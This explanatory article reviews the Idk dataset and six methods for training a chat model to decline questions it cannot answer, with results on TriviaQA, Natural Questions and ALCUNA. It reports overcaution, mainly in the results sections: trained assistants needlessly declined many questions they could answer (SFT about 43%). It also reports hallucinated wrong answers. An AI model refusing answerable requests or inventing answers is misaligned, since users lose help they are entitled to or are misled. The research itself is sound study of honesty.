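# The Idk dataset: testing whether AI assistants know what they don't know

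## How the Idk dataset decides what an assistant knows

AI chat assistants run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. When a user asks for a fact the model never learned, the assistant usually guesses, and the guess reads as fluently as a correct answer. Researchers call such errors hallucinations. An assistant that declined these questions would be easier to trust, but to train one, researchers must first find out which questions it cannot answer.

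Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) built the Idk ("I don't know") dataset for *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* by labelling a large set of trivia questions as known or unknown to a particular model. In most of their experiments, that model was Llama-2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-parameter assistant from Meta. They then tested whether the assistant could learn to answer the known questions and decline the unknown ones in ordinary language. Without this training it hardly ever declined, and a search of its replies for phrases such as "I don't know", "not sure" and "Sorry" found very few. The ten authors, from Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, posted a preprint in January 2024 and published the work that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

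### Four possible outcomes

The scoring scheme comes from an earlier study with two of the same authors, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023). That study drew a grid of "knowledge quadrants" based on what a model knows and whether it is aware of knowing it. Cheng and colleagues turned the quadrants into four outcomes that a program can count. Suppose the question is who wrote the novel *The Eagle Has Landed*. The reference answer is Jack Higgins.

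| Outcome | Abbreviation | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | IK-IK ("I know I know") | The assistant names Jack Higgins |
| Justified refusal | IK-IDK ("I know I don't know") | The assistant declines, and the question has the label "unknown" for this model |
| Needless refusal | IDK-IK ("I don't know I know") | The assistant declines, and the question has the label "known" |
| Wrong answer | IDK-IDK ("I don't know I don't know") | The assistant names some other author |

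Cheng and colleagues treat the truthful rate as their most important score. It is the share of all questions that the assistant either answers correctly or justifiably refuses to answer.

The label matters only when the assistant declines to answer. If the assistant names Higgins, the program counts a correct answer even if the question is labeled "unknown". If it names somebody else, the program counts a wrong answer even if the model usually gets the question right. The abbreviations therefore fit a little loosely, since an occasional slip on a familiar fact is counted as "I don't know I don't know". A refusal raises or lowers the truthful rate depending on the label, which rests on a decision the researchers made before the test began.

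### From trivia questions to labels

The questions come from TriviaQA, which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) compiled from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. Trivia enthusiasts wrote the questions for people to enjoy, and they average 14 words. Joshi and colleagues intended the collection to test reading comprehension and supplied documents with the questions. Cheng and colleagues left the documents out, so the model had to answer from what it had learned in training.

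The researchers drew ten replies from the model for each question. They set the temperature to 1.0, so the program picked each next piece of text at random according to the model's own probabilities, and the replies could differ. They also set top-p to 0.9, which limited the choice to the most likely candidates that together made up 90% of the probability. The model should answer correctly nearly every time if it has learned a fact well, and only some of the time if it has learned it less well, so the share of correct replies is the measure of its confidence.

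Cheng and colleagues then marked the replies, ten for each of almost 99,000 questions, by text matching, which counts a reply as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. TriviaQA suits this method fairly well. In a sample of 200 questions, Joshi and colleagues found that about 93% of the answers were Wikipedia article titles, which tend to be names or short phrases.

Cheng and colleagues justify text matching by citing about 90% agreement with human judges, a figure from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang and colleagues, 2023). In that study, people marked the answers of five question-answering systems by hand. On TriviaQA, text matching agreed with them on between 89.8% and 92.3% of answers, depending on the system. For GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, human markers accepted 78.4% of the answers and text matching accepted 71.0%, and the two disagreed on 7.7%. It follows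 that roughly 7.5% of all answers were right but rejected by text matching, and roughly 0.2% were wrong but accepted. For instance, text matching rejects "Leo Messi" if the reference list holds only "Lionel Messi". Marking errors therefore push questions in the Idk dataset towards the "unknown" label. Wang and colleagues themselves concluded that text matching is not suitable for evaluating this kind of question answering.

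A question counts as known if the model's share of correct replies reaches a cut-off called the Ik threshold. With ten replies per question, the threshold can be set from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. A question that the model answers correctly eight times in ten is known at a threshold of 0.8 but unknown at 1.0. Cheng and colleagues set the threshold to 1.0 for their main experiments, so a single wrong reply marks a question as unknown.

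Finally, each question needs an example reply for the assistant to learn from. For a known question, this is one of the correct replies the model itself produced, so the assistant is trained only on facts the model could already supply. For an unknown question, it is always the same refusal, which opens with "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge" and closes by admitting uncertainty about the answer. In the worked example, the model got the question right four times out of five, so the assistant learns from a correct answer if the threshold is 0.8 and from the refusal if it is 1.0. The fixed wording also makes scoring easy, because a program can detect a refusal by looking for the sentence.

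Cheng and colleagues split TriviaQA's 87,622 training questions into 78,899 for training and 8,763 for validation, which is used to choose between versions of the trained model. TriviaQA does not publish the answers to its test questions, so they built their own test set from its 11,313 development questions. For Llama-2-7b-chat at the threshold of 1.0, 45.05% of the test questions (about 5,100) are known and 54.95% (about 6,200) are unknown.

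Those percentages apply to one model. The researchers' code repository, OpenMOSS's *Say-I-Dont-Know*, has four Idk datasets, one each for Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-2-70b-chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-Chat. Each split has the same number of questions in all four datasets. Only the labels differ, with fewer questions marked unknown for the larger Llama model.

### Chance in the ten replies

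Ten replies are a small sample, and requiring all ten to be correct is demanding. If the model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it gets all ten right is *p*¹⁰. At *p* = 0.95 this is about 60%, so a question the model answers correctly 95% of the time still has about a 40% chance of being labeled "unknown". The table compares the chance of ten correct answers with the chance of at least eight, which a threshold of 0.8 requires.

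| True rate of correct replies | Chance of "known" at threshold 1.0 | Chance of "known" at threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | over 99% |
| 95% | 60% | 99% |
| 90% | 35% | 93% |
| 80% | 11% | 68% |
| 70% | 3% | 38% |

Some questions will fall close to any threshold, but a threshold of 1.0 puts the cutoff among questions that the model answers very well. A question that the model answers correctly about 93% of the time has an even chance of getting ten correct replies out of ten and being labelled as known. If Cheng and colleagues drew ten new replies for every question, many questions with true rates between 80% and 99% would change labels. This affects the test set as much as the training set, so a refusal that counts as justified might have counted as needless on another draw.

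Text matching makes the problem somewhat worse, because the ten-out-of-ten rule labels a known question as unknown if the matching misses just one unusually phrased answer among ten correct replies.

Labelling and testing also used different ways of generating answers. The labels are based on random sampling, but in nearly all the tests the assistant used greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most likely next piece of text. A model that gives the right answer in eight random draws out of ten will often give it under greedy decoding too. The assistant would therefore probably have answered quite a few of the "unknown" questions correctly under greedy decoding.

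### Whether consistent answers amount to knowledge

Cheng and colleagues grant that it is hard to determine exactly which questions a model knows the answers to, because it holds different facts with different degrees of confidence. They therefore judge knowledge by behaviour, and count a model as knowing an answer if all ten of its replies to the question are correct. This is a sensible standard for people using the assistant, because they need answers they can rely on, and ten correct replies in a row are decent evidence of reliability.

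A strict standard also makes it harder for a model to pass by luck. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example, credited to Owain Evans, of a request to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random would be right about 75% of the time and would look well informed. With ten samples, it would pass a threshold of 0.7 more than three times in four, but a threshold of 1.0 only about 6% of the time.

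Still, a model can answer consistently without knowing the answer. If it always makes the same guess for a certain type of question, it will score ten out of ten wherever that guess happens to be right. A model that learned a falsehood from its training text may also repeat it ten times. The Idk procedure then labels the question "unknown" and trains the assistant to say it doesn't know, even though its replies showed no uncertainty. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), who use a similar procedure in *Alignment for Honesty*, address this problem openly. They assume that on general-knowledge questions like those in TriviaQA, a wrong answer is more likely to be an invention than a false belief, and that current models don't normally withhold an answer they have. The first assumption seems reasonable for quiz questions, but much less so for topics surrounded by popular misconceptions.

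A model can also know a fact and still fail to answer a question about it. Yang and colleagues cite research in which models fitted their training text perfectly but could not use the facts flexibly when questioned. All ten Idk replies answer the same wording of a question, so the dataset marks a fact as unknown if the model would retrieve it only under another wording. Yang and colleagues call their use of correct output to approximate knowledge "far from perfect" and leave better approximations to future work.

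A harder problem is that an assistant trained on such labels might learn to decline any question that looks difficult, without drawing on anything about itself, since obscure questions are obscure for every model. Kadavath and colleagues examined this with two models of the same size and design, trained on different text. They trained each model to estimate the probability that it could answer a given question, then compared the estimates on questions that only one of the two got right. Model A's estimates averaged 0.463 on the questions only it could answer and 0.408 on those only model B could answer. Model B's averaged 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on model A's. Each model favoured its own questions by only about six percentage points, so the estimates may well have reflected mostly general difficulty. Cheng and colleagues insist on labels made for the particular model because of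 the same concern, and they tested the effect of using another model's labels.

"Known" in the Idk dataset is therefore best read as "reliably answered in this wording". That property is useful to train on, but it is narrower than awareness, the subject of the paper's title.

### Earlier ways of drawing the line

SelfAware, the dataset that Yin and colleagues published with their quadrants, classifies the same questions as unanswerable for every model. It contains 1,032 questions that three annotators agreed nobody can answer, such as whether humanity is alone in the universe, and 2,337 answerable ones from existing collections, including TriviaQA. GPT-4, the best model they tested, scored 75.47% at distinguishing the two groups, compared with 84.93% for two human volunteers. The score is F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions identified with the share of questions flagged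 as unanswerable that really were. Yin and colleagues reasoned that a model plausibly knows the answerable questions because Wikipedia covers them, but their own results are evidence against this, since GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of those questions correctly. An assistant that declined the answerable questions it would get wrong would score lower on SelfAware, whereas the Idk labels would count those refusals as correct. *Abstain-R1* (2026), on training models to abstain, still includes SelfAware among its benchmarks but reports only the refusal rate on the unanswerable questions.

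Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had already judged what a model knows by that model's own answers, and Cheng and colleagues take the idea of repeated sampling partly from them. Kadavath's team drew 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they put 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know" into the training data, from which the model learned to estimate a probability of about two thirds. An extra output attached to the model gave this probability as a number. Given one question it could answer and one it couldn't, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, would rate the answerable one higher about 86% of the time. They counted a question as answerable if more than half the answers were correct, but used this cut-off only to compute such scores. The Idk dataset gives up the gradations in exchange for a reply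 that a user can read. If a model answers a question correctly eight times in ten, the earlier method trains it to estimate 80%, while the Idk dataset trains it to say that it doesn't know.

Two groups had trained models to express ignorance shortly before the Idk preprint appeared. In *R-Tuning*, published in November 2023, Zhang, Diao and colleagues argue that a model which sees only correct answers in training learns to guess. They had the model answer each training question once, compared its answer with the reference, and added "I am sure" to the training text if the two matched or "I am unsure" if they didn't. The Idk dataset uses ten replies per question because a single attempt can't distinguish a reliable answer from a lucky one. The training targets also differ. The main version of R-Tuning keeps the correct answer before "I am unsure", even though the model failed to produce it,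 while the Idk refusal contains no answer.

Zhang and colleagues also tried sorting the questions without using the reference answers, although the training text still included them. They sampled ten answers per question, measured how much these varied, and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. If a model gave the same wrong answer ten times, this rule would treat it as certain, but the Idk procedure would label the question "unknown". The rule also marks half of the questions as unsure for any model, whereas the share that the Idk procedure labels "unknown" depends on how well the model answers them.

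The most closely related work is a December 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues, which shares a co-author, Xipeng Qiu, with the Idk paper. They also used TriviaQA, the Llama-2 chat models, ten sampled replies and a fixed refusal, but their training set had only 8,000 questions. Their basic method counted a question as known if at least one of the ten replies was correct, so a question that the model gets right only 10% of the time would count as known about 65% of the time. The Idk rule requires all ten replies to be correct, so given the same ten replies, the two rules disagree about every question with between one and nine correct answers.

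## Six ways to make an assistant decline what it cannot answer

After labelling the questions, Cheng and colleagues tried six ways of getting Llama-2-7b-chat to answer those labelled as known and decline the rest. One only adds an instruction to the question, while the other five require further training.

### Prompting

Idk-Prompting puts a short instruction before each question. Under this instruction, the model should answer the question or, if it doesn't know the answer, "only reply with 'I don't know'". The method doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

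The model sees no labels or examples, so it has to rely on its existing notion of what counts as knowing. The researchers want it to refuse even questions it would answer correctly eight times in ten, but the instruction doesn't include this requirement. Cheng and colleagues also warn that the method may not work on models that don't follow instructions well.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses. Here the questions and the target responses both come straight from the Idk dataset. The model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts the weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

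L(SFT) = −E[ (1/N) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

In this formula, *x* is the question, *y* is the target response and N is the number of tokens in the response. The term p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, given the question and the response so far. Its logarithm is zero if the model is certain of the token and falls steeply as the probability approaches zero. The minus sign makes the loss large when the token is unlikely. Summing and dividing by N averages the loss over the response, and E averages it over the dataset.

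The refusal is always worded the same way, so a model should soon learn to finish it once it has begun. The model then mostly has to learn whether to open with "This question is beyond" or with an answer. SFT on this dataset is therefore close to training a yes-or-no judgement that the model expresses in its first few words. But SFT only trains the model to imitate the target replies and does not use wrong answers as examples to avoid.

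Cheng and colleagues trained for ten epochs, or passes through the data, on eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs), and kept the version that did best on the validation questions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model needed 32 GPUs. Its version with the lowest validation loss tended to decline many questions it could answer, so they kept the last version instead. They suspected that the model's earlier alignment training caused this.

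### Building the preference pairs

Preference optimization can train a model to avoid certain responses, because each training example pairs a better response with a worse one. Cheng and colleagues built one set of these pairs and used it for three methods.

They first fine-tuned the model on half of the Idk dataset, then sampled several of its replies to each question in the other half. For a known question, they used a correct reply as the chosen response and the fixed refusal as the rejected one. For an unknown question, they used the refusal as the chosen response and an incorrect reply as the rejected one. The table shows this procedure for two invented cases at a threshold of 1.0.

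| Step | Known question | Unknown question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which planet is closest to the Sun? | Who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*? |
| Original model's ten replies | Ten correct | Eight correct |
| New replies after fine-tuning on half the data | "Mercury" and some refusals | "Jack Higgins", "Frederick Forsyth" and some refusals |
| Chosen response | "Mercury" | The refusal |
| Rejected response | The refusal | "Frederick Forsyth" |

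The correct reply "Jack Higgins" is left out, because only an incorrect reply can serve as the rejected response to an unknown question. Neither pair contrasts a correct answer with an incorrect one, so training on them can teach a model when to answer but doesn't directly teach it which answer is right.

The rules may also produce pairs with a larger share of known questions than the dataset has, which would encourage the model to answer. A known question yields a pair if at least one new reply is correct, but an unknown question yields one only if the fine-tuned model still gave a wrong answer. If the model declined every time, there is no reply to use as the rejected one.

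### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the pairs without a separate model to score replies. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. Suppose each reply *y* to a question *x* has a numerical reward, and the chance that a judge prefers one reply to another depends on the difference between their rewards. Suppose also that training seeks a high average reward while keeping the model close to a fixed starting point, called the reference model. The best model then satisfies this equation:

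r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Here r is the reward, π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives to the whole reply, and π₀(y | x) is the reference model's probability for the same reply. The constant β sets how strongly training holds the two models together. Z(x) is the same for every reply to a question, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. That leaves a loss made up of probabilities that a program can compute directly:

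L(DPO) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ) ]

The chosen response is y⁺ and the rejected response is y⁻. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into 0.5. In the Idk experiments, π₀ is the model fine-tuned on half the data, and β is 0.1.

At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63. It falls by the same amount if the chosen response becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. The loss depends only on the relative size of the two ratios, so DPO can reduce the loss while making the chosen response less likely.

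Later work has found this in practice. In *DPO-Shift* (2025), the average log-likelihood of both chosen and rejected responses fell after DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls a fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement", because the lost probability moves to other text. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. Cheng and colleagues trained with DPO for only one epoch.

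### Why DPO needed an extra term

With the DPO loss alone, the Idk model sometimes failed to produce the refusal sentence accurately. Cheng and colleagues therefore added the SFT loss on the chosen response, multiplied by a weight α:

L = L(DPO) + α L(SFT)

They tried five weights at two thresholds. The table gives the truthful rate for each combination.

| Ik threshold | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 |
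|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.28% | 72.39% | 72.06% | 72.31% | 72.08% |
| 1.0 | 66.14% | 77.89% | 76.68% | 75.55% | 75.72% |

At the threshold of 1.0, giving the extra term a weight of only 0.01 raised the truthful rate by almost 12 percentage points. At 0.5, the model wrote the refusal properly without the term, and adding it lowered the rate by about two points. Cheng and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 in their main experiments.

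Likelihood displacement is a plausible reason for the failure, though Cheng and colleagues don't propose it. The refusal is the chosen response for unknown questions and the rejected response for known ones, so training pushes the same sentence's probability up in some pairs and down in others. *Unintentional Unalignment* proves, for a simplified case with a single pair, that an added SFT term never itself pushes down the chosen response's probability. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found little decline in the probability of chosen responses when training with such a term, but did not test training without it. None of this explains why the Idk model failed at one threshold and not at the other.

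*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) also got its best result with a small weight on the SFT term. It used the same combined loss and tried weights from 0.01 to 0.5, and 0.03 did best on AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of chat quality. At 0.5, the SFT term was already about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training.

Part of the 12-point gain may come from the scoring. The scoring program detects refusals by looking for a fixed sentence, so it would normally count a reworded refusal as a wrong answer, even though a user would understand it. Even with the extra term, the DPO model sometimes reworded its refusals on ALCUNA, a set of questions about invented entities, and there the researchers searched for a shorter phrase instead. The figure of 66.14% may therefore understate how often the model declined when it should have. The 77.89% is also the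 DPO score in the main test results, which suggests that the comparison of weights used the test questions. If so, picking the best of five weights would slightly inflate DPO's score.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found a similar split between judgement and wording in responses to harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language. SFT made the refusals more fluent. Adding DPO reduced refusals of harmless requests to 11% while the model still refused every harmful one, but 94–95% of its refusals were then of low linguistic quality. DPO trains a model to prefer one response over another without training it to write either of them well.

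### Best-of-ten sampling

The fourth method, Idk-BoN, leaves the choice between answering and declining to a second model. Cheng and colleagues started this reward model from the model they had fine-tuned on half the data and trained it on the preference pairs for one epoch, with the loss

L(RM) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

The reward model takes a question and a response and returns a score, r. Its loss shrinks as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's. This loss has the same form as the DPO loss, with scores in place of probability ratios.

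For each question, the fine-tuned model samples ten replies with the same settings used in the labelling. The reward model scores all ten, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Ten replies are usually enough to include different kinds of response for the reward model to compare. If the fine-tuned model declines a question in only 20% of draws, at least one of the ten replies will be a refusal about 89% of the time. The same is true of a correct answer that it gives in 20% of draws.

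The reward model's training prepares it less well to choose between two answers than between an answer and a refusal. In the example of *The Eagle Has Landed*, its training would favour the refusal over "Frederick Forsyth". But no training pair ranked "Jack Higgins" above "Frederick Forsyth", so any ability to rank them correctly must come from other comparisons or from the underlying model's earlier training.

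### Proximal policy optimization

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, so the model learns from scores on its own attempts. Cheng and colleagues began with the same fine-tuned model and reward model as in best-of-ten sampling. During training, the model writes new replies to the questions used for the reward model, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the critic, learns to predict these scores. The advantage, A, is how much better a reply did than the critic predicted. Each update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

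Large updates based on a few scored replies can damage a model. PPO limits them with a clipped objective, which training tries to make as large as possible. Its standard form is

J = E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) ]

The ratio ρ is the probability of a token under the model being updated divided by its probability under the version that generated the reply. The clip function limits this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

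The rule limits the gain from changing a token's probability in the right direction, but not the penalty for changing it in the wrong one. When ε = 0.2 and the probability has already grown by half, an advantage of 1 makes the two terms 1.5 and 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, so raising the probability further gains nothing. If the advantage is −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.5, so training still pushes the probability back down at full strength.

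The preprint has "max" where the standard formula has "min". Read literally, this would remove the limit in the first case and the pressure in the second. It is probably a sign error, since −min(a, b) equals max(−a, −b), so "max" would be correct if the minus sign were inside the brackets. Cheng and colleagues trained with Microsoft's existing DeepSpeed-Chat code, so the misprint is unlikely to have affected the experiment. They also made only one pass over each batch of new replies, so the ratio had little chance to move far from 1.

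### Hindsight instruction relabeling

Each trained model so far has a single level of caution, set by the Ik threshold of its training data. Hindsight instruction relabeling (HIR) makes that level adjustable. The name comes from an earlier method that turns feedback on a model's replies into instructions.

Cheng and colleagues combined the ten Idk datasets for thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 and added one in which every response is a refusal. In front of each question they put a sentence stating the model's "current knowledge expression confidence level", which they calculated as

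confidence level = 1.1 − Ik threshold

The strictest ordinary dataset, with a threshold of 1.0, gets a level of 0.1, and the loosest gets 1.0. The all-refusal set counts as a threshold of 1.1 and gets a level of 0. The researchers then used standard supervised fine-tuning on the whole collection for three epochs. They did not need to sample more replies for labeling, because the original ten already determine the label at every threshold.

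Suppose the model originally answered a question correctly eight times in ten. The question counts as known at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8, so it appears with a correct answer at confidence levels from 1.0 down to 0.3 and with the refusal at 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The full collection therefore includes this question with eight answers and three refusals. A question with three correct replies would get three answers and eight refusals. HIR thus recovers much of the gradation that a single threshold loses, somewhat like the mixed labels of Kadavath and colleagues.

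After training, a user who can't tolerate errors sets the level to 0.1, and one who would rather have more answers sets it to 1.0. A level of 0.9 corresponds to a threshold of 0.2, at which two correct replies in ten were enough for a question to count as known. It does not mean that 90% of the answers will be correct.

### What each method costs

All the trained methods require labelling, but they differ in the resources they need for training and use. The figures below are for the seven-billion-parameter model, and every GPU is an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory.

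| Method | Training after labelling | GPUs | Replies generated per question in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | None for training | 1 |
| SFT | Ten epochs on the Idk dataset | 8 | 1 |
| DPO | SFT on half the data, then one epoch on the pairs | 8 | 1 |
| Best-of-ten | SFT on half the data, then one epoch for the reward model | 8 for SFT, 4 for the reward model | 10, each scored by the reward model |
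| PPO | The same two steps as best-of-ten, then one epoch of PPO | 32 for the PPO step | 1 |
| HIR | Three epochs on eleven relabelled datasets | 8 | 1 |

Best-of-ten takes little computing to train, but it has to generate about ten times as much text for every question a user asks. PPO's extra computing comes during training, when the model has to keep writing new replies. DPO avoids this because Cheng and colleagues sampled its replies once, beforehand. Ouyang and colleagues used 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing for SFT on their largest models and 60 for PPO, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second.) Cheng and colleagues don't state how many hours their runs took, so the GPU counts show how much hardware each method needed at once, not how much computing it used in total.

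### Released code and data

OpenMOSS released the four Idk datasets and training code for all five trained methods. The preference pairs are available only for Llama-2-7b-chat at the 1.0 threshold, so anyone repeating the DPO experiment at 0.5 or on another model must build new pairs. In the abstract of the conference version, Cheng and colleagues count the preference data as part of the Idk dataset.

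The preprint gives a learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, of 0.0001 for SFT, but the command in the repository uses 0.00002, a fifth of that. The batch size works out to 32 in both, and both give a learning rate of 0.00002 for HIR. It is unclear which SFT rate produced the published scores. The choice could affect four of the methods, SFT itself and the three that start from a model trained with it (DPO, best-of-ten and PPO).

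The repository's instructions could mislead readers in two other ways. The command for best-of-ten draws its candidates from the original Llama-2-7b-chat, while the preprint describes drawing them from the fine-tuned model. The original model hardly ever declines, so running the command as written would give the reward model few refusals to pick from. The instructions also show example output from the scoring program for a file labelled as SFT results, but the scores match those the preprint reports for best-of-ten. OpenMOSS last changed the repository on 5 February 2024, according to an index that checked it in April 2025, so these discrepancies were still there more than a year after the preprint appeared.

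## How well the assistants answered and declined

Cheng and colleagues compared the methods by their truthful rate, which is the share of responses that are either correct answers or justified refusals. They used it because it gives the probability that a user receives a truthful response. Each wrong answer or needless refusal lowers it by the same amount.

### Results on TriviaQA

The table gives the preprint's results for Llama-2-7b-chat on the 11,313 test questions. The last column is the gain over prompting in percentage points.

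| Method | Correct answers | Justified refusals | Truthful rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.36% | 29.58% | 66.93% | – |
| SFT | 28.57% | 46.19% | 74.75% | 7.82 |
| DPO | 39.30% | 38.59% | 77.89% | 10.96 |
| Best-of-ten | 38.37% | 40.59% | 78.96% | 12.03 |
| PPO | 35.90% | 40.57% | 76.47% | 9.54 |
| HIR | 27.36% | 48.55% | 75.91% | 8.98 |

The trained assistants all scored within about four points of one another, but with different mixes of correct answers and justified refusals. SFT and HIR, which train the model only to imitate target replies, answered fewer than 29% of the questions correctly. The three methods that use preference pairs answered 36% to 39% correctly but produced fewer justified refusals. Cheng and colleagues call the loss of correct answers under SFT a form of "alignment tax", meaning usefulness given up in exchange for better behaviour.

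With this many questions, each truthful rate has a sampling margin of roughly 0.8 points either way. Best-of-ten's lead over SFT is well beyond that margin. Its one-point lead over DPO is less certain, because the preprint gives only one score per method and a second training run might reverse the order.

The table has no row for the assistant without any training or instruction. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, measured it on the same test questions and found 54.0% right and 46.0% wrong. When they added the same "I don't know" instruction, correct answers fell to 37.0%, close to the 37.36% above, so the two teams' figures seem comparable.

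The untrained assistant answered 54.0% of the questions correctly, although the labels mark only 45.05% as known. Cheng and colleagues treat 45.05% as an upper bound on correct answers, but the assistant exceeded it by nine points because a correct answer counts whatever the label. Zhu and colleagues make a related mistake when they say SFT lowered accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57%, since by their own measurement it started at 54.0%.

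### How often the assistants declined known and unknown questions

Dividing the refusals by the number of questions in each group shows how well an assistant separated the two.

| Measure | Prompting (estimate) | SFT | Best-of-ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown questions declined | 54% | 84% | 74% |
| Known questions declined | 25% | 43% | 26% |
| Share of its answers that were right | 63% | 83% | 80% |

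For SFT, the preprint gives all four outcomes, including 19.24% needless refusals and 6.00% wrong answers. The corresponding figures for best-of-ten, 11.53% and 9.51%, come from the mislabelled example output in OpenMOSS's code repository. The prompting column is an estimate because it uses the 21.7% wrong-answer rate that Zhu and colleagues measured with the same instruction.

After SFT, the assistant declined more questions of both kinds, including more than four in ten of those it knew the answer to. Best-of-ten declined about as many known questions as the prompted assistant did, but 20 percentage points more of the unknown ones. This is better evidence than the SFT result that the assistant got better at telling known questions from unknown ones.

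Other papers report such rates directly. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests models that answer from supplied passages, reports a false refusal rate for answerable questions and a missed refusal rate for unanswerable ones. On the Idk labels, the equivalent rates for SFT would be 43% and 16%. *I Don't Know* (2024), which adds a special output token for uncertainty, reports how often the model uses the token on questions the base model got wrong and on questions the base model got right.

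*Alignment for Honesty*, by Yang and colleagues, uses a similar pair of scores. The over-conservativeness score is the share of questions the original model got right that the trained model declines. The prudence score is the share of questions neither model answers correctly that the trained model declines. The honesty score is the average of prudence and (1 − over-conservativeness). The Idk rates only roughly approximate these scores, because they use the ten-reply labels and do not exclude questions the trained model newly answers correctly. Averaged the same way, they give about 71% for SFT and 74% for best-of-ten. An assistant that declined every question, or none, would get 50%.

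The same breakdowns show that the truthful rate overstates how well the assistants recognised what they knew. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues interpret the 78.96% as the share of questions for which the model can determine whether it knows the answer. But the known questions that best-of-ten answered made up 33.52% of the test, and the unknown questions it declined made up 40.59%, so its decisions matched the labels on 74.11%. SFT's matched on 72.00%. The rest of each truthful rate comes from correct answers to questions labelled unknown, minus wrong answers to known ones. Such answers account for about half of best-of-ten's four-point lead over SFT.

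Correct answers to unknown questions were fairly common. Best-of-ten answered about 26% of the unknown questions and must have got at least a third of those right, because it gave more correct answers in total than the number of known questions it answered.

### Search queries and invented entities

All the training questions came from TriviaQA, so an assistant might have learned something specific to quiz questions. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested on two other sources without further training. One was Natural Questions, which contains real queries that people typed into Google. They labelled 3,610 of these with the same ten-reply procedure, which marked 24.65% as known and the rest as unknown. Some of the extra unknown labels may be marking errors, because text matching agrees with human judges less often here, on a little over 80% of answers.

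ALCUNA's questions are about artificial entities made by altering the attributes of real ones. No model can have learned about these entities, so all 8,857 questions count as unknown.

| Method | Natural Questions: correct answers | Natural Questions: justified refusals | Natural Questions: truthful rate | Gain over prompting | ALCUNA: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 19.75% | 41.72% | 61.47% | – | 91.67% |
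| SFT | 15.93% | 53.99% | 69.92% | 8.45 | 98.01% |
| DPO | 20.91% | 45.60% | 66.51% | 5.04 | 98.08% |
| Best-of-ten | 20.55% | 47.40% | 67.95% | 6.48 | 98.32% |
| PPO | 23.13% | 42.08% | 65.21% | 3.74 | 92.66% |
| HIR | 15.40% | 56.90% | 72.30% | 10.83 | 98.96% |

The gains here are differences between the truthful rates. The preprint gives PPO's gain as 3.47, apparently with two digits swapped. It also describes the trained models as better than prompting on every measure, but SFT and HIR gave fewer correct answers than the prompted assistant.

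Every trained assistant still had a higher truthful rate than the prompted one on Natural Questions, so some of the training carried over, but not all of it. SFT declined 84% of the unknown questions on TriviaQA but 72% on Natural Questions. Best-of-ten fell from 74% to 63%, and PPO fell from 74% to 56%, almost level with the prompted assistant's 55%. PPO's gain over the prompted assistant on Natural Questions came almost entirely from answering more questions correctly.

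The ranking also changed, with HIR first and all three preference-based methods below SFT. Cheng and colleagues attribute the preference-based methods' fall to preference optimization encouraging the model to answer. The mix of labels alone can produce such a reversal. On TriviaQA, best-of-ten's decisions matched the labels two points more often than SFT's. If each method had declined the same proportions of known and unknown questions on Natural Questions as it did on TriviaQA, SFT would have been about 3.5 points ahead, because three quarters of the Natural Questions set is unknown.

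The ALCUNA scores are high even for the prompted assistant. An unfamiliar name is probably a clearer sign that the model doesn't know the answer than a partly learned fact about a familiar one. But the set has no answerable questions, so a high score could come from general caution as easily as from recognising that the entities are invented.

### What an assistant that always declined would score

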